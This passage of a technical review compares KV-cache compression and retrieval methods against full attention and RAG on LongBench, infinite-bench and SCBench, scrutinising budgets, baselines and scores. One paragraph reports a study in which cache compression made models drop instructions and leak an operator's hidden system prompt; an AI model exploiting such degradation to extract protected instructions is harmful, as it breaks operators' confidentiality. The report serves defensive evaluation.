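The stated budget often leaves out some of the tokens. Tang and colleagues apply Quest, and every method they compare it with, only from the third layer on, because attention in the first two layers is too spread out. Li, Dong and colleagues do the same. In a 32-layer model with a context of 131,072 tokens, using a budget of 1,024 tokens in 30 layers and full attention in the other two gives an average of 9,152 tokens per layer. On an average HotpotQA item, the same setting gives about 1,760 tokens per layer. Exempting the first two layers does not favour any method in these tables, but it means that a budget of 1,024 tokens here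 is not comparable with the same budget in a paper that compresses every layer.

ParisKV's budget of 100 tokens likewise excludes the first few tokens of the input, a window of 256 recent tokens and a buffer of up to 512 new ones. Qi and colleagues say they gave rival methods at least as large an effective budget, but one rival, FreeKV, gets only 448 tokens in total. ParisKV uses more than that once its buffer is a fifth full.

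### Results on LongBench

Li, Dong and colleagues made the broadest comparison on LongBench. They ran several methods on Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the scores over 13 English and code datasets, the same ones used in *Double-P*. The oracle picks the tokens with the highest true attention. Double Sparse scores keys using a few of their dimensions.

| Method | Setting | Share of input attended to | Average |
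|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | – | 100% | 50.58 |
| Oracle | 1,024 tokens | 13.7% | 50.31 |
| RaBitQCache | 95% target | 21.5% | 50.63 |
| Quest | 256 tokens | 3.4% | 36.71 |
| | 1,024 tokens | 13.7% | 46.52 |
| | 4,096 tokens | 45.7% | 49.24 |
| | 8,192 tokens | 70.8% | 50.43 |
| Double Sparse | 1,024 tokens | 13.7% | 50.28 |
| PQCache | 10% | About 10% | 50.34 |
| MagicPIG | 150 tables | Varies | 49.95 |
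| KIVI | 2 bits | 100% | 50.13 |
| SnapKV | 1,024 entries | About 14% | 44.91 |

RaBitQCache has the highest average, but six different methods are within 0.7 points of full attention, which is less than the sampling error of the average. The table distinguishes Quest and SnapKV at small budgets from the rest, but the differences among RaBitQCache, PQCache and Double Sparse are too small to rank them. PQCache and Double Sparse also reach similar averages with a smaller share of the input. The paper's main table lists RaBitQCache's budget as 17.3% for both base models, but that figure is for LongChat, and the detailed results give 21.5% for Llama.

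How close Quest comes to full attention depends heavily on the base model. Tang and colleagues tested it on six LongBench datasets with LongChat and found that 1,024 tokens came close to the full cache. The rerun produced a similar result on LongChat, where Quest with 1,024 tokens scores 35.30 and full attention scores 35.78. On Llama 3.1 8B, Quest trails by four points. This may be because four query heads share each set of keys in Llama 3.1, while each head in LongChat has its own. Double Sparse, by contrast, does far worse on LongChat than on Llama, scoring 9.52 against 50.28. The LongChat score is so far below the baseline that a faulty setting seems more likely than a weakness of the method.

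Li, Dong and colleagues also report attention recall, the share of the true attention that the selected tokens carry. Recall is useful for debugging but a poor substitute for a score. On Llama 3.1 8B, Quest with 1,024 tokens has a recall of 82.6% and scores 46.52, while Double Sparse with 256 tokens has a recall of only 42.7% but scores 49.06. How much attention a method misses apparently matters less than which tokens it misses.

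Scores for the same method don't carry over from one paper to another either. Qi and colleagues tested ParisKV on *LongBench v2*, not on LongBench, with PQCache at a 20% budget:

| Base model | Full attention | ParisKV | PQCache | MagicPIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25.84 | 24.60 | 17.91 | 16.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.59 | 33.07 | 25.50 | 10.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 13.12 | 28.43 | 19.90 | 13.92 |

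Each question has four options, so random guessing would score between about 21% and 29% on the 503 questions in 19 runs out of 20. Only two scores in the table are clearly better than guessing. On the last model, ParisKV beats full attention by 15 points, but full attention scored far below chance. That model reasons at length before it answers, and the limit of about 1,500 output tokens may often have cut it off. Only the Qwen3-8B row supports the conclusion that ParisKV roughly keeps the quality of full attention.

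An extended version of the table adds six more methods. The overall scores of three of them (Quest, SOCKET and Twilight) are consistent with a test of 251 questions rather than 503. Those three probably ran on half the test, so their scores don't belong in the same ranking as the others.

PQCache's results also conflict between sources. Qi and colleagues report that on *RULER* with 128K tokens, it finds the simplest hidden needle in 5% of cases. In the LongBench run, with half the share of tokens, it finds the right passage in 99.5% of PassageRetrieval-en items. Longer inputs may explain part of the gap, but a 5% score on a task that full attention solves perfectly is reason to check the implementation.

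For ∞Bench, *RetrievalAttention* uses seven tasks: PassKey, Number, KV, En.Dia, En.MC, Code.Debug and Math.Find. On KV, it adds results for a larger budget of 2,000 keys. Readers can use these results to tell whether a low score comes from the search or from the budget. But an average that combines the KV score from the larger budget with the other scores from the smaller one does not measure performance at a single budget.

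### Fixed and adaptive budgets

As noted earlier, 1,024 tokens are a large part of a short LongBench item and a tiny part of a long one. An adaptive method spreads its tokens differently. Li, Dong and colleagues recorded what RaBitQCache used on Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version of the same model, with a 90% target, and compared it with Quest at a fixed 1,024:

| Dataset | Full attention, score | Quest, tokens | Quest, score | RaBitQCache, tokens | RaBitQCache, score |
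|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews | 26.71 | 994 | 26.90 | 857 | 26.74 |
| LCC | 57.71 | 1,021 | 47.99 | 923 | 57.30 |
| Qasper | 50.96 | 1,020 | 48.09 | 1,309 | 49.89 |
| HotpotQA | 64.91 | 1,021 | 61.43 | 2,289 | 64.94 |
| MuSiQue | 44.61 | 1,021 | 40.55 | 2,691 | 44.16 |
| NarrativeQA | 35.03 | 1,021 | 32.26 | 3,551 | 34.66 |
| All 13 | 54.62 | 1,019 | 50.69 | 1,992 | 54.58 |

RaBitQCache leads Quest by 3.9 points on average but uses nearly twice as many tokens, so the averages don't show how much of the lead comes from better selection. The two datasets on which Quest uses slightly more tokens are a fairer test. The methods tie on MultiNews, where ROUGE-L rarely separates methods, but RaBitQCache leads by nine points on LCC. Better selection therefore explains at least some of its lead. Measuring how much would require rerunning Quest with RaBitQCache's average token count for each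 dataset.

SparQ, another method in that comparison, attends to a fixed quarter of the input. It averages 2,633 tokens but still scores 53.76, lower than RaBitQCache, mostly because of a seven-point loss on MuSiQue. Attending to more tokens as the input grows evidently doesn't guarantee that a method selects the ones relevant to the question.

Eviction papers increasingly set the cache budget as a percentage too. *DropKV* (2026) gives every method 5% of the cache. Its own method averages 45.51 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.87 points ahead of the best of seven older ones. Five percent is about 130 tokens of an average MultiNews item and 1,490 of an average NarrativeQA item, so a percentage budget is strict on short inputs, where a fixed number of tokens is lenient. Plotting scores at several budgets, separately for short and long datasets, avoids having to choose between the two rules, neither of which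 is neutral.

### What the model has read before selection starts

All six methods leave prefill at full attention. Selection begins when the model starts to write.

Much of the work may be done by the end of prefill, as with Hwang's oracle, because the question's tokens may already hold information from the whole document. Prefill also produces the first token of the answer, using ordinary attention. If a model answers an En.MC question with a single letter, a method that starts after prefill has no effect on the score.

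KV and En.Sum, the two tasks on which Hwang's oracle clearly lost accuracy, also have the longest answers of the ∞Bench tasks in that test. KV is hard for other reasons too, but the pattern fits the idea that these methods have little chance to fail when answers are short. If a model opens with "The answer is", the response is longer and they have slightly more chance to fail.

These methods therefore test whether a model can write an answer from a small part of its cache after it has read everything. To test whether it can read selectively, a method has to restrict attention during prefill, as InfLLM does. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SCBench*, list which methods do so:

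| When the method acts | Examples | Prefill | Cache after prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| While reading | A-shape, Tri-shape, MInference | Selective | All entries |
| Before reading | LLMLingua-2, which shortens the prompt | Full attention on the shorter text | All entries of the shorter text |
| After reading | StreamingLLM, SnapKV, PyramidKV | Full | A fixed number of entries |
| While writing | Quest, RetrievalAttention | Full | All entries |

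StreamingLLM is in the third row because Li, Jiang and colleagues apply it after full prefill. In the InfLLM comparison, it also restricted attention while the model read the input, which is a much harder condition. Two tables can therefore report results for StreamingLLM with the same number of cache entries but under different conditions.

With A-shape, every token attends to the start of the input and to a recent window. Tri-shape differs only in that the last stretch of the prompt, which contains the question, attends to everything. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that this change improved accuracy on the first request. Letting the question attend to the whole document recovers some of the accuracy lost to sparse attention, and all methods that leave prefill unchanged have that advantage.

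In an intermediate test, Tang and colleagues let the model read the document with full attention, then fed it the question one token at a time, as if it were decoding. The model therefore had to rely on Quest's selection to find the evidence while processing the question. This is stricter than the usual run, in which the question is part of prefill, so a paper that reruns Quest in the usual way gives it an easier task.

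### When the question arrives

Both suites usually put the question after the document and ask it once, which suits SnapKV. In the LongBench comparison above, SnapKV discards most of each PassageRetrieval-en input and still scores 98.5.

Eviction methods do much worse when the question comes after the text. Tang and colleagues hid a pass key in 10,000 tokens of text and asked for it only after the model had read them. With a budget of 512 tokens, Quest found the key in 100% of cases, StreamingLLM in 5%, H2O in 3%, and TOVA, which discards the entry with the least current attention at each step, in 8%. With 100,000 tokens of text and a budget of 1,024, Quest scored 96% and the others at most 2%. This was a custom test, not ∞Bench's PassKey, and it put H2O at a particular disadvantage. H2O normally ranks tokens by the attention they received during reading, but to save memory the testers counted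 attention only from the question onward.

SCBench tests this directly, by asking several questions about each document. It has 931 sessions with 4,853 questions, about five per session, and inputs that average 227,000 tokens. In one mode the questions form a conversation. In the other they are separate requests that reuse the same cache, as commercial services do to avoid reading a document twice. The 12 tasks fall into four groups:

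- finding exact strings: a value for a key, a string with a given beginning and end, and a chain of variable assignments
- finding content by meaning: a function from its description, and questions about novels in English, Chinese and multiple-choice form
- using the whole input: learning from hundreds of examples, summarization, and statistics of a long list
- doing two things at once: summarizing while finding a needle, and finding functions while looking up keys.

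Several SCBench tasks extend ∞Bench tasks. SCBench groups En.QA's 351 questions into 69 sessions by shared document, which implies that they cover about 69 novels, fewer than the roughly 100 estimated earlier.

Li, Jiang and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight models. Eviction methods did well on the first question in a session but lost accuracy on later ones, while methods that kept the whole cache tended to improve as the session went on. The accuracy of eviction methods also fell sharply once the cache shrank to a quarter of its full size, whereas RetrievalAttention and KIVI held up under stronger compression. Losses were greatest on tasks that require retrieving exact strings and small on tasks that use the whole input, because many parts of a text can support a summary but only one entry holds the value of a random key.

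Even RetrievalAttention, which keeps every entry, lost accuracy as the model generated more text and the entries that mattered changed. A single LongBench question with a 32-token answer would reveal neither this change nor the loss on the second question.

### Tests of what the suites leave out

Bocharnikov and colleagues looked at another gap, tasks that need many facts at once. Their Text2JSON dataset has 500 texts averaging 20,100 tokens, and the model extracts 3 to 20 records from each, such as product specifications or medical staff. The scorer checks every item for an exact match, so each missing field lowers the score. They deliberately kept the texts moderate in length to separate the effect of the number of facts from the difficulty of very long inputs.

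The group analyzed ShadowKV to find where it failed on this task and on a synthetic one with many needles. Its compression of keys was too coarse even when it loaded ten times as many tokens. Without that compression, it could nearly match full attention only by loading 5% to 10% of the tokens, three to six times its default. The oracle needed fewer, because many of the eight-token groups that ShadowKV ranked highly contained nothing useful.

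To remedy this, they dropped the groups and kept a one- or two-bit copy of every key, which brought accuracy close to that of full attention. RaBitQCache and ParisKV also keep a small code for each key, so three teams have moved away from page summaries in similar ways. LongBench results alone would not have given them a strong reason to change, because ShadowKV's defaults looked adequate on tasks with few facts and many papers leave out PassageCount, the most demanding LongBench task.

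Compression methods can also lose instructions. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2026) tested five eviction methods, including StreamingLLM, SnapKV and H2O, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using prompts with several instructions. Some instructions degraded much faster than others, until the model ignored them completely. In the group's practical example, compression made the model more likely to reveal a hidden system prompt from its operator. How often the prompt leaked depended on the method, the order of the instructions and which instructions lost more cache entries. Simple changes to the eviction rules reduced the problem.

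A LongBench prompt has one task and repeats its instructions at the end, where most methods keep them in the cache. A method can therefore match full attention on LongBench and still be unsafe for a chatbot whose rules are at the start of a long conversation.

### Quality and cost in the same test

Papers often measure accuracy in one setup and speed in another. Agrawal and Mayer (2026), in *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*, measured both for four methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They included no KV-retrieval method. TurboQuant rotates vectors and stores them in three or four bits, and CaM merges discarded entries into the ones it keeps. These are the Llama scores:

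| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Qasper | MultiFieldQA-en | TriviaQA | MultiNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 55.72 | 44.27 | 45.76 | 53.92 | 91.65 | 27.15 |
| KIVI, 4 bits | 55.99 | 46.63 | 45.42 | 54.74 | 91.66 | 26.95 |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits | 56.10 | 45.07 | 46.03 | 53.31 | 90.13 | 16.16 |
| SnapKV, keeping 25% | 59.20 | 49.41 | 46.37 | 56.06 | 92.04 | 23.04 |
| CaM | 59.80 | 51.33 | 47.32 | 56.42 | 91.71 | 17.56 |

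CaM beats the full cache on all five question-answering and few-shot datasets, probably because the two were run with different code. The full-cache scores came from KIVI's code, while CaM and SnapKV ran in another toolkit, KVPress. Agrawal and Mayer conclude that compression can improve accuracy, but CaM did not shrink the cache at all on NarrativeQA and shrank it only by a factor of 1.17 to 1.26 on Qasper. It acts after every 32 tokens of output, and LongBench limits HotpotQA answers to 32 tokens, so it had almost no opportunity to act there. CaM can't gain four points by leaving the cache unchanged. A full-cache run in KVPress would show whether the difference in code explains the gain.

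The evidence of a loss is clearer in the summaries. SnapKV drops four points on MultiNews, a larger drop than ROUGE-L usually shows, and CaM drops nearly ten. TurboQuant scores almost the same with three bits (16.39) as with four, so its low score may be due to a fault in the implementation rather than lost precision.

SnapKV cut the cache to a quarter of its full size, but generated tokens only about as fast as the full cache on Llama, though faster on Mistral. KIVI and CaM were somewhat slower than the full cache, and TurboQuant was much slower. None of the methods shortened the wait for the first token on Llama, which is expected because they do not change prefill. On NarrativeQA inputs of more than 8K tokens, that wait was 3.87 seconds with the full cache and 3.98 seconds with SnapKV.

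Published speedups should be compared as carefully as scores. Li, Dong and colleagues found that no rival method's code ran faster than full attention in vLLM, a widely used and highly optimized program for running models. They therefore reported each method's speed relative to full attention in its own system. By that measure, RaBitQCache is up to 2.16 times as fast overall, but a method with a high ratio can still be slower than full attention in better-optimized software.

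ParisKV's advantage is mainly in capacity, on inputs far longer than those in LongBench. For one request of 128K tokens, it is slower than full attention, taking 43.0 seconds to reach the first token, compared with 33.3, and 24.4 milliseconds per output token, compared with 23.1. At 384K tokens, full attention runs out of GPU memory, while ParisKV takes 37.2 milliseconds per output token. ParisKV also leaves room for more requests at once, which raises total output to more than twice that of full attention. At a million tokens, it takes 49 milliseconds per step, compared with 830 for MagicPIG and 2,179 for PQCache.

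### What a fair table must state

A reader can judge a comparison of KV-cache methods only if it gives these settings:

- **Base model and baseline.** The exact model, and a full-cache score from the same code, prompts and items as each method.
- **Prefill.** Whether the document and the question each went through full attention.
- **Question.** Its position, whether the method could use it to choose entries, and how many questions shared one cache.
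- **Tokens attended to.** The average per layer for each dataset, counting exempt layers, first tokens, recent windows and buffers. An adaptive method needs its measured average, and a fixed-budget rival needs a run at the same number.
- **Tokens stored.** How many entries survive prefill, and whether the number grows with the answer.
- **Bytes.** GPU and CPU memory at a stated input length, including codes, bounds, hashes and scaling factors.
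- **Answer length.** The output limit and the average number of tokens the model wrote after the first, since a method that starts after prefill affects only those.
- **Time.** Seconds to the first token and milliseconds for each later one, with the hardware, the number of simultaneous requests and the fastest available full-attention program as the reference.

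## Text retrieval and other external memory against reading the whole input

With Quest, SnapKV and similar methods, the model reads the whole document and then looks back at only part of it. With external memory, a search program selects passages from the document, and the model reads only those. Studies comparing this approach with full reading on LongBench and ∞Bench disagree. In 2023, Bai and colleagues found that retrieval helped only models that were weak on long inputs. In July 2024, Zhuowan Li, Cheng Li and colleagues found in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* that reading the whole input did better on average for all three models they tested. That September, Yu, Xu and Akkiraju found the opposite on the same ∞Bench novels in *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models*. Most of the disagreement comes from how much text the search returned and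 how much of each book the full-context baseline could read.

### The pipeline and its settings

RAG works much the same way in all these studies. A program splits the document into chunks of fixed length. An embedding model, trained to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings, turns the question $q$ and each chunk $c_i$ into vectors. The program scores each chunk by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction,

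$$s_i=\cos\big(\text{emb}(q),\,\text{emb}(c_i)\big)$$

and puts the $k$ chunks with the highest scores into the prompt, along with the question. The tester has to choose the retriever, the length and number of the chunks, and their order.

| Comparison | Retriever | Chunks in the prompt | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, Contriever or BM25 | 7 of 200 words or 3 of 500 | 2,000 |
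| Zhuowan Li and colleagues | Contriever or Dragon | 5 of 300 words | 2,000 |
| Fountas and colleagues | all-mpnet-base-v2 or NV-Embed-v2 | 5 of 300 words | 2,000 |
| Yu and colleagues | BGE-large | 128 to 384 of 128 tokens | 16,000 to 48,000 |

Zhuowan Li and colleagues left out tasks that have no question to search with, but Fountas and colleagues ran RAG on them. On GovReport, the five retrieved chunks contained about a sixth of an average report, yet RAG scored 29.9, compared with 34.5 for the full report. As with StreamingLLM, the loss is probably small more because of how ROUGE-L scores summaries than because the selection was good.

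### LongBench's own experiment

Bai and colleagues tested three retrievers and two chunk sizes on the eight question-answering datasets. These are the averages:

| Base model | Whole input | ada-002, 7×200 | ada-002, 3×500 | Contriever, 7×200 | Contriever, 3×500 | BM25, 7×200 | BM25, 3×500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 40.7 | 39.9 | 38.6 | 37.8 | 36.9 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
| Llama2-7B-chat-4k | 19.9 | 24.0 | 22.7 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
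| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 36.1 | 34.4 | 32.7 | 32.5 | 32.4 | 25.7 | 26.5 |

With the best retrieval setting, the averages changed by −2%, +21% and −5%. Llama 2 gained because its 4K window could not hold the whole input. Middle truncation removed about two-thirds of an average HotpotQA item and three-quarters of an average MuSiQue item. On those two datasets, Llama 2 scored 25.4 and 9.4 with the truncated documents, no better than with no document (25.5 and 9.8). Retrieval raised the scores to 34.7 and 17.3 because the search could reach the deleted text and its chunks fitted in the window. Retrieval did not make Llama 2 better at using the text it received, and ChatGLM2 scored 10 points higher with chunks from the same search.

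The small change for GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k combines larger changes in both directions. Its score rose from 37.7 to 44.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA and fell from 61.2 to 53.6 on the Chinese MultiFieldQA. The gain on 2WikiMultihopQA is surprising, since its questions often need two searches. But 1,400 words is more than a quarter of the length of an average item in that dataset, so the chunks had a fair chance of including the second article.

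BM25, an older formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, did much worse than the embedding models in English. On the English MultiFieldQA, it cut GPT-3.5's score from 52.3 to 30.1. On the Chinese version, GPT-3.5 scored 55.0 with BM25, slightly higher than with ada-002 at the same chunk size. Since BM25 worked on the same kind of question in Chinese, its English text processing may have been faulty, so this table is weak evidence against word-based search.

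### Retrieval tasks and random identifiers

Xiao and colleagues compared InfLLM on three ∞Bench tasks with a RAG system that used the embedding model E5-mistral-7B-instruct as its retriever. InfLLM beat the RAG system 100 to 89.2 on PassKey, 96.1 to 65.4 on Number and 96.8 to 13.2 on KV.

The KV result follows from what the two kinds of search compare. An embedding model represents a whole chunk with one vector. Random identifiers carry little meaning, so all the chunks in a KV list get similar vectors, and one matching identifier hardly changes them. Attention has a separate key for every token, so heads that detect earlier occurrences of a sequence can match the question's identifier, which is about 23 tokens long, piece by piece. InfLLM also searches again for every token of the answer, so after copying the start of the value it can look up the rest.

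This advantage depends on the base model, because InfLLM's KV score drops to 5.0 when Llama 3 8B replaces Mistral 7B. With either model, an exact string search would find every pair, so the comparison shows a weakness of embeddings, not of external memory in general.

The gaps on PassKey and Number seem to come from the particular RAG system. Fountas and colleagues' RAG system, which uses Llama 3.1 8B and NV-Embed-v2, scores 100 on PassKey and 99.8 on Number. Xiao and colleagues name their retriever but don't give the size or number of chunks.

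Their system scores 31.8 on KV, which is probably not a real improvement over 13.2. The usual JSON layout puts a space between identifiers, so a program that counts words by spaces would put about 150 pairs into a 300-word chunk. Five chunks would then hold 750 of the roughly 2,000 pairs, and choosing them at random would include the right pair more than a third of the time. They would also contain about 45,000 tokens rather than 2,000. Measuring chunks in tokens would avoid this problem when running RAG on KV.

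Even on PassKey, a RAG score can depend on a few words in the question. Zhuowan Li and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model with a million-token window, with each of three questions:

| Question | RAG | Whole input |
|---|---|---|
| What is the pass key? | 80.3 | 65.3 |
| What is the special token hidden inside the texts? | 4.6 | 69.3 |
| Which of two pass keys is larger, the first or the second? | 47.6 | 64.2 |

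The original question repeats the words "pass key" from the hidden sentence, which makes that sentence easy to find. Without those words, the search nearly always fails. On the third question, RAG does about as well as a coin toss. Reading the whole input scores about 65% on all three versions, which is low for a task that GPT-4 had solved completely.

### EM-LLM, RAG and full context

The EM-LLM paper contains the most detailed three-way comparison. With Llama 3.1 8B, EM-LLM averages 51.6 on 15 LongBench datasets, compared with 39.3 for full context and 36.4 for RAG with NV-Embed-v2. Fountas and colleagues conclude that EM-LLM surpasses full-context models on most tasks. A breakdown by type of task does not support this:

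| LongBench datasets | RAG | Full context | EM-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six English QA datasets | 41.6 | 43.8 | 41.3 |
| GovReport, QMSum, MultiNews | 27.2 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| TriviaQA | 88.1 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| PassageRetrieval-en | 65.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| TREC, SAMSum, LCC, RepoBench-P | 15.5 | 12.7 | 61.6 |
| All 15 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 51.6 |

EM-LLM's lead over full context comes entirely from the four datasets in the fifth row. On the other 11, full context scores 49.0 and EM-LLM 47.9. Full context gets only 4.5 on TREC and 19.3 on LCC, where InfLLM gets 71.0 and 65.8 with the same base model. The EM-LLM team ran its method on its own hardware but used an API for full context. APIs normally add the chat format, which LongBench's official settings omit for few-shot learning and code, including these four datasets. The model probably replied in conversational sentences that the scorer couldn't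 use.

The same four datasets account for about four-fifths of EM-LLM's lead over RAG, and RAG's scores on them show the same symptom. PassageRetrieval-en accounts for most of the rest. RAG's score of 65.5 there may be due to chunks that separate a passage from its number. On the QA datasets, RAG is level with EM-LLM, and with Llama 3 8B as the base model, RAG is slightly ahead, 39.7 to 38.1.

RAG achieved this with far less text than EM-LLM. Its five chunks of 300 words come to between 2,000 and 2,400 tokens of ordinary English. EM-LLM could attend to 8K tokens at each step, half of them recent and half retrieved, and each layer could retrieve different ones. An average item in Qasper, MultiFieldQA-en or 2WikiMultihopQA fits within that limit, so EM-LLM often did not have to leave anything out.

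The search also takes computation, however. NV-Embed-v2 is a version of Mistral 7B, so running it over every chunk takes roughly as much arithmetic as reading the document once with a model of similar size, though the system can reuse the vectors for later questions about the same document. The much smaller all-mpnet-base-v2, with 110 million parameters, needs much less computation, but with Llama 3 it lowers the QA average from 39.7 to 35.8.

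On six ∞Bench tasks, EM-LLM averages 66.7, full context 66.3 and RAG 59.0. Without the KV task, RAG leads with 64.4, ahead of full context (61.1) and EM-LLM (60.6). On En.MC, the only one of the six tasks about novels, RAG answers 64.2% of the questions correctly, full context 58.1% and EM-LLM 44.5%. Full context's small deficit to RAG is unsurprising, because the model could not fit an average novel in its window. But RAG answers 45 more of the 229 questions correctly than EM-LLM, with only about 1% of the book in its prompt. For multiple-choice questions about novels, this result favours ordinary text search over EM-LLM's event memory.

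### The request not to use external retrieval

Zhang and colleagues ask users of ∞Bench not to apply external retrieval before giving the model its input. They make this request in their description of Code.Debug, because that task's four answer options name the functions to inspect. A program can search for the four names, cut out the four functions and give the model a few hundred tokens instead of 114,700. They hoped that models would eventually do the task without the options.

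The reason applies only to Code.Debug, so published RAG scores on that task conflict with the request, but RAG results on the novels don't seem to. The Code.Debug scores should not be ranked with scores from models that read the code. Fountas and colleagues' RAG system scored 22.6, which is within the range of guessing, so it gained nothing from the shortcut, but a system with exact text search might gain a great deal.

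Other ∞Bench tasks have similar shortcuts. Exact search solves KV, and Zhang and colleagues note that a Python interpreter can easily solve Code.Run. A few lines of code would also find the median in Math.Find or the running totals in Math.Calc. For a system that can search text or run code, scores on these tasks mostly measure whether it used its tools correctly. A tester should report them separately from the scores on novels and leave them out of any average that compares ways of reading.

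### Why the verdicts on novels differ

Zhuowan Li and colleagues used seven LongBench datasets and the two ∞Bench tasks with questions about English novels. On the LongBench datasets, reading the whole input scored higher than retrieving five chunks, by 7.6 points with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 13.1 with GPT-4o and 3.6 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The gaps on the novels were much larger for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The next table compares these results with those of Yu and colleagues, who used Llama 3.1 70B.

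| Model | Input | Tokens | En.QA | En.MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole novel | About 190K | 43.1 | 85.6 |
| | 5 chunks | 2K | 19.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | Novel cut to fit | 117K | 32.4 | 76.4 |
| | 5 chunks | 2K | 14.4 | 41.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Novel cut to fit | 16K | 14.7 | 34.5 |
| | 5 chunks | 2K | 15.4 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Novel cut to fit | 117K | 34.3 | 71.6 |
| | Chunks in order of similarity | 16K (En.QA), 24K (En.MC) | 38.4 | 81.2 |
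| | Chunks in original order | 16K | 44.4 | 84.7 |
| | | 24K | 45.5 | 88.7 |
| | | 48K | 47.3 | 85.6 |

The two studies differ most in how much text they retrieve. One retrieves five chunks, about 1% of a novel, and the other retrieves 48K tokens, a quarter of one. Many En.QA questions ask for a total or for one of several similar events, so 1% of the book will rarely contain all the evidence.

LongBench's documents are too short to show what happens when larger amounts of text are retrieved. When Zhuowan Li and colleagues gave Gemini more retrieved chunks, its LongBench average rose from 37.9 with five chunks to 41.2 with ten and 44.1 with 50, compared with 45.5 for the whole input. But 50 chunks contained 95% as many tokens as the full documents, so RAG was mostly reordering the text rather than selecting from it.

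The order of the chunks also matters. RAG systems usually put the best match first, which scrambles the events of a story. Yu and colleagues put the selected chunks back in their original order. This raised En.QA from 38.4 to 44.4 with 128 chunks and En.MC from 81.2 to 88.7 with 192 chunks, but made little difference with eight. Restoring the order plausibly helps with questions about what happened at a second meeting, since the model needs to know which meeting came first. But chunks sorted by similarity also beat the Llama baseline on both tasks, so order alone can't explain why the two studies disagree.

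Yu and colleagues argue that too much irrelevant text distracts the model. In their tests, scores first rise and then fall as they add chunks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scores highest with 16K tokens on both En.QA and En.MC, while the larger Llama scores highest with 48K on En.QA and 32K on En.MC. This supports their argument, but they chose the best amounts using the test questions, which inflates the results somewhat.

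Their baseline also received an average of only 117K tokens per novel, while the search covered the whole text, which averages 192,600 tokens in En.QA. Some of RAG's gain must therefore come from passages that the baseline did not receive, as with Llama 2 on LongBench. The comparison does not separate this from the benefit of removing distractions. Testing only novels that fit in the window would separate the two.

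Gemini did read whole novels, and it scored 43.1 on En.QA and 85.6 on En.MC, below Yu and colleagues' best results for Llama with retrieved text. But Yu and colleagues copied those Gemini scores from the earlier study, which used a prompt with the instruction to answer "based only on the provided passage". Without that instruction, Gemini scored 49.2 and 90.8, higher than Llama with any amount of retrieved text. If the Llama prompts also lacked the instruction, these higher scores are the fairer comparison, and RAG no longer leads.

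The choice of retriever may also help explain the different verdicts. Gemini gets 51.1 on En.MC with five chunks from Contriever, but the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B gets 64.2 with five chunks of the same length from NV-Embed-v2. The prompts differed too, so the retriever may not explain the whole gap. In Zhuowan Li and colleagues' test, replacing Contriever with Dragon changed Gemini's average over the nine datasets by less than a point.

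### Sending each question to one method or the other

RAG and full reading gave identical answers to 63% of the questions in that study, including many that both got wrong. Zhuowan Li and colleagues therefore proposed Self-Route, which tries RAG first because it needs less computation. The model receives the retrieved chunks and an instruction to write "unanswerable" if they don't contain the answer. If the model writes "unanswerable", the system gives it the whole document.

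With GPT-4o, Self-Route averaged 48.9 over the nine datasets, compared with 48.7 for full reading, and used 61% of the tokens. With Gemini, it used 38% of the tokens but scored 3.3 points lower than full reading, and the two tasks about novels account for about half of that loss. Gemini treated the chunks as sufficient for 56% of En.QA questions, and its score on that task fell from 43.1 to 37.5. Saving tokens without losing accuracy depends on whether the model can detect missing evidence, which is hard when a question asks for a total and the chunks contain only some of the amounts.

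The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo need more caution. On MuSiQue, Self-Route scores 34.44, while full reading scores 17.92 and RAG 16.41. A system that only chooses between two answers can't score more than the sum of their scores, which is 34.33 here, so routing alone can't explain the gain. Some of Self-Route's answers must have been better than those in the separate runs, probably because the routing prompt was worded differently.

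The group also had Gemini classify the questions it had labeled unanswerable from the chunks. On the three multi-document datasets, most of these questions required searches that depended on the results of earlier ones. NarrativeQA questions often relied on events the story never states directly, and QMSum questions were often too general to match any particular passage.

Self-Route runs a search and makes a first attempt at an answer even on questions that need the whole document. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) calls this approach failure-driven and instead has the model choose a method before any retrieval. That could avoid the wasted attempt, but the model has to choose without knowing how good the search results will be.

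### Memory for tasks without a question

*MemoRAG* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is designed for questions that make poor search queries and for tasks that have no question. A memory model reads the entire document one window at a time. After each window, it keeps the keys and values of a few special memory tokens and discards those of the ordinary text. Given a task, the model drafts a rough answer from this compressed memory. The system uses the draft as the search query and writes the final answer from the retrieved passages.

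For a government report, the draft might list the main findings, which a search can match to passages much more easily than the instruction "write a summary". Mistakes in the draft are acceptable because it is used only to find text. Qian and colleagues trained the memory model by rewarding drafts that led to good final answers. They report that MemoRAG outperformed ordinary RAG and long-context models that read the input directly on tasks from both suites.

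Unlike most RAG systems, MemoRAG needs a language model to read the full document before it can answer the first question. It can store the compressed memory and reuse it, so this initial reading is easier to justify for many questions about one document than for the single question in a LongBench item. A fair comparison would include the memory model's reading time.

Bai and colleagues tested a simpler approach on LongBench, in which each model summarized every chunk and then wrote the final summary from those short summaries. GPT-3.5's average on the four summarization datasets fell from 23.9 to 18.0, and Llama 2's fell from 18.5 to 8.6. Only scores on VCSUM, the Chinese meeting dataset, improved. Text summarized twice shares fewer words with the reference, so ROUGE-L may exaggerate the loss of content.

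### Repeated searches and memory agents

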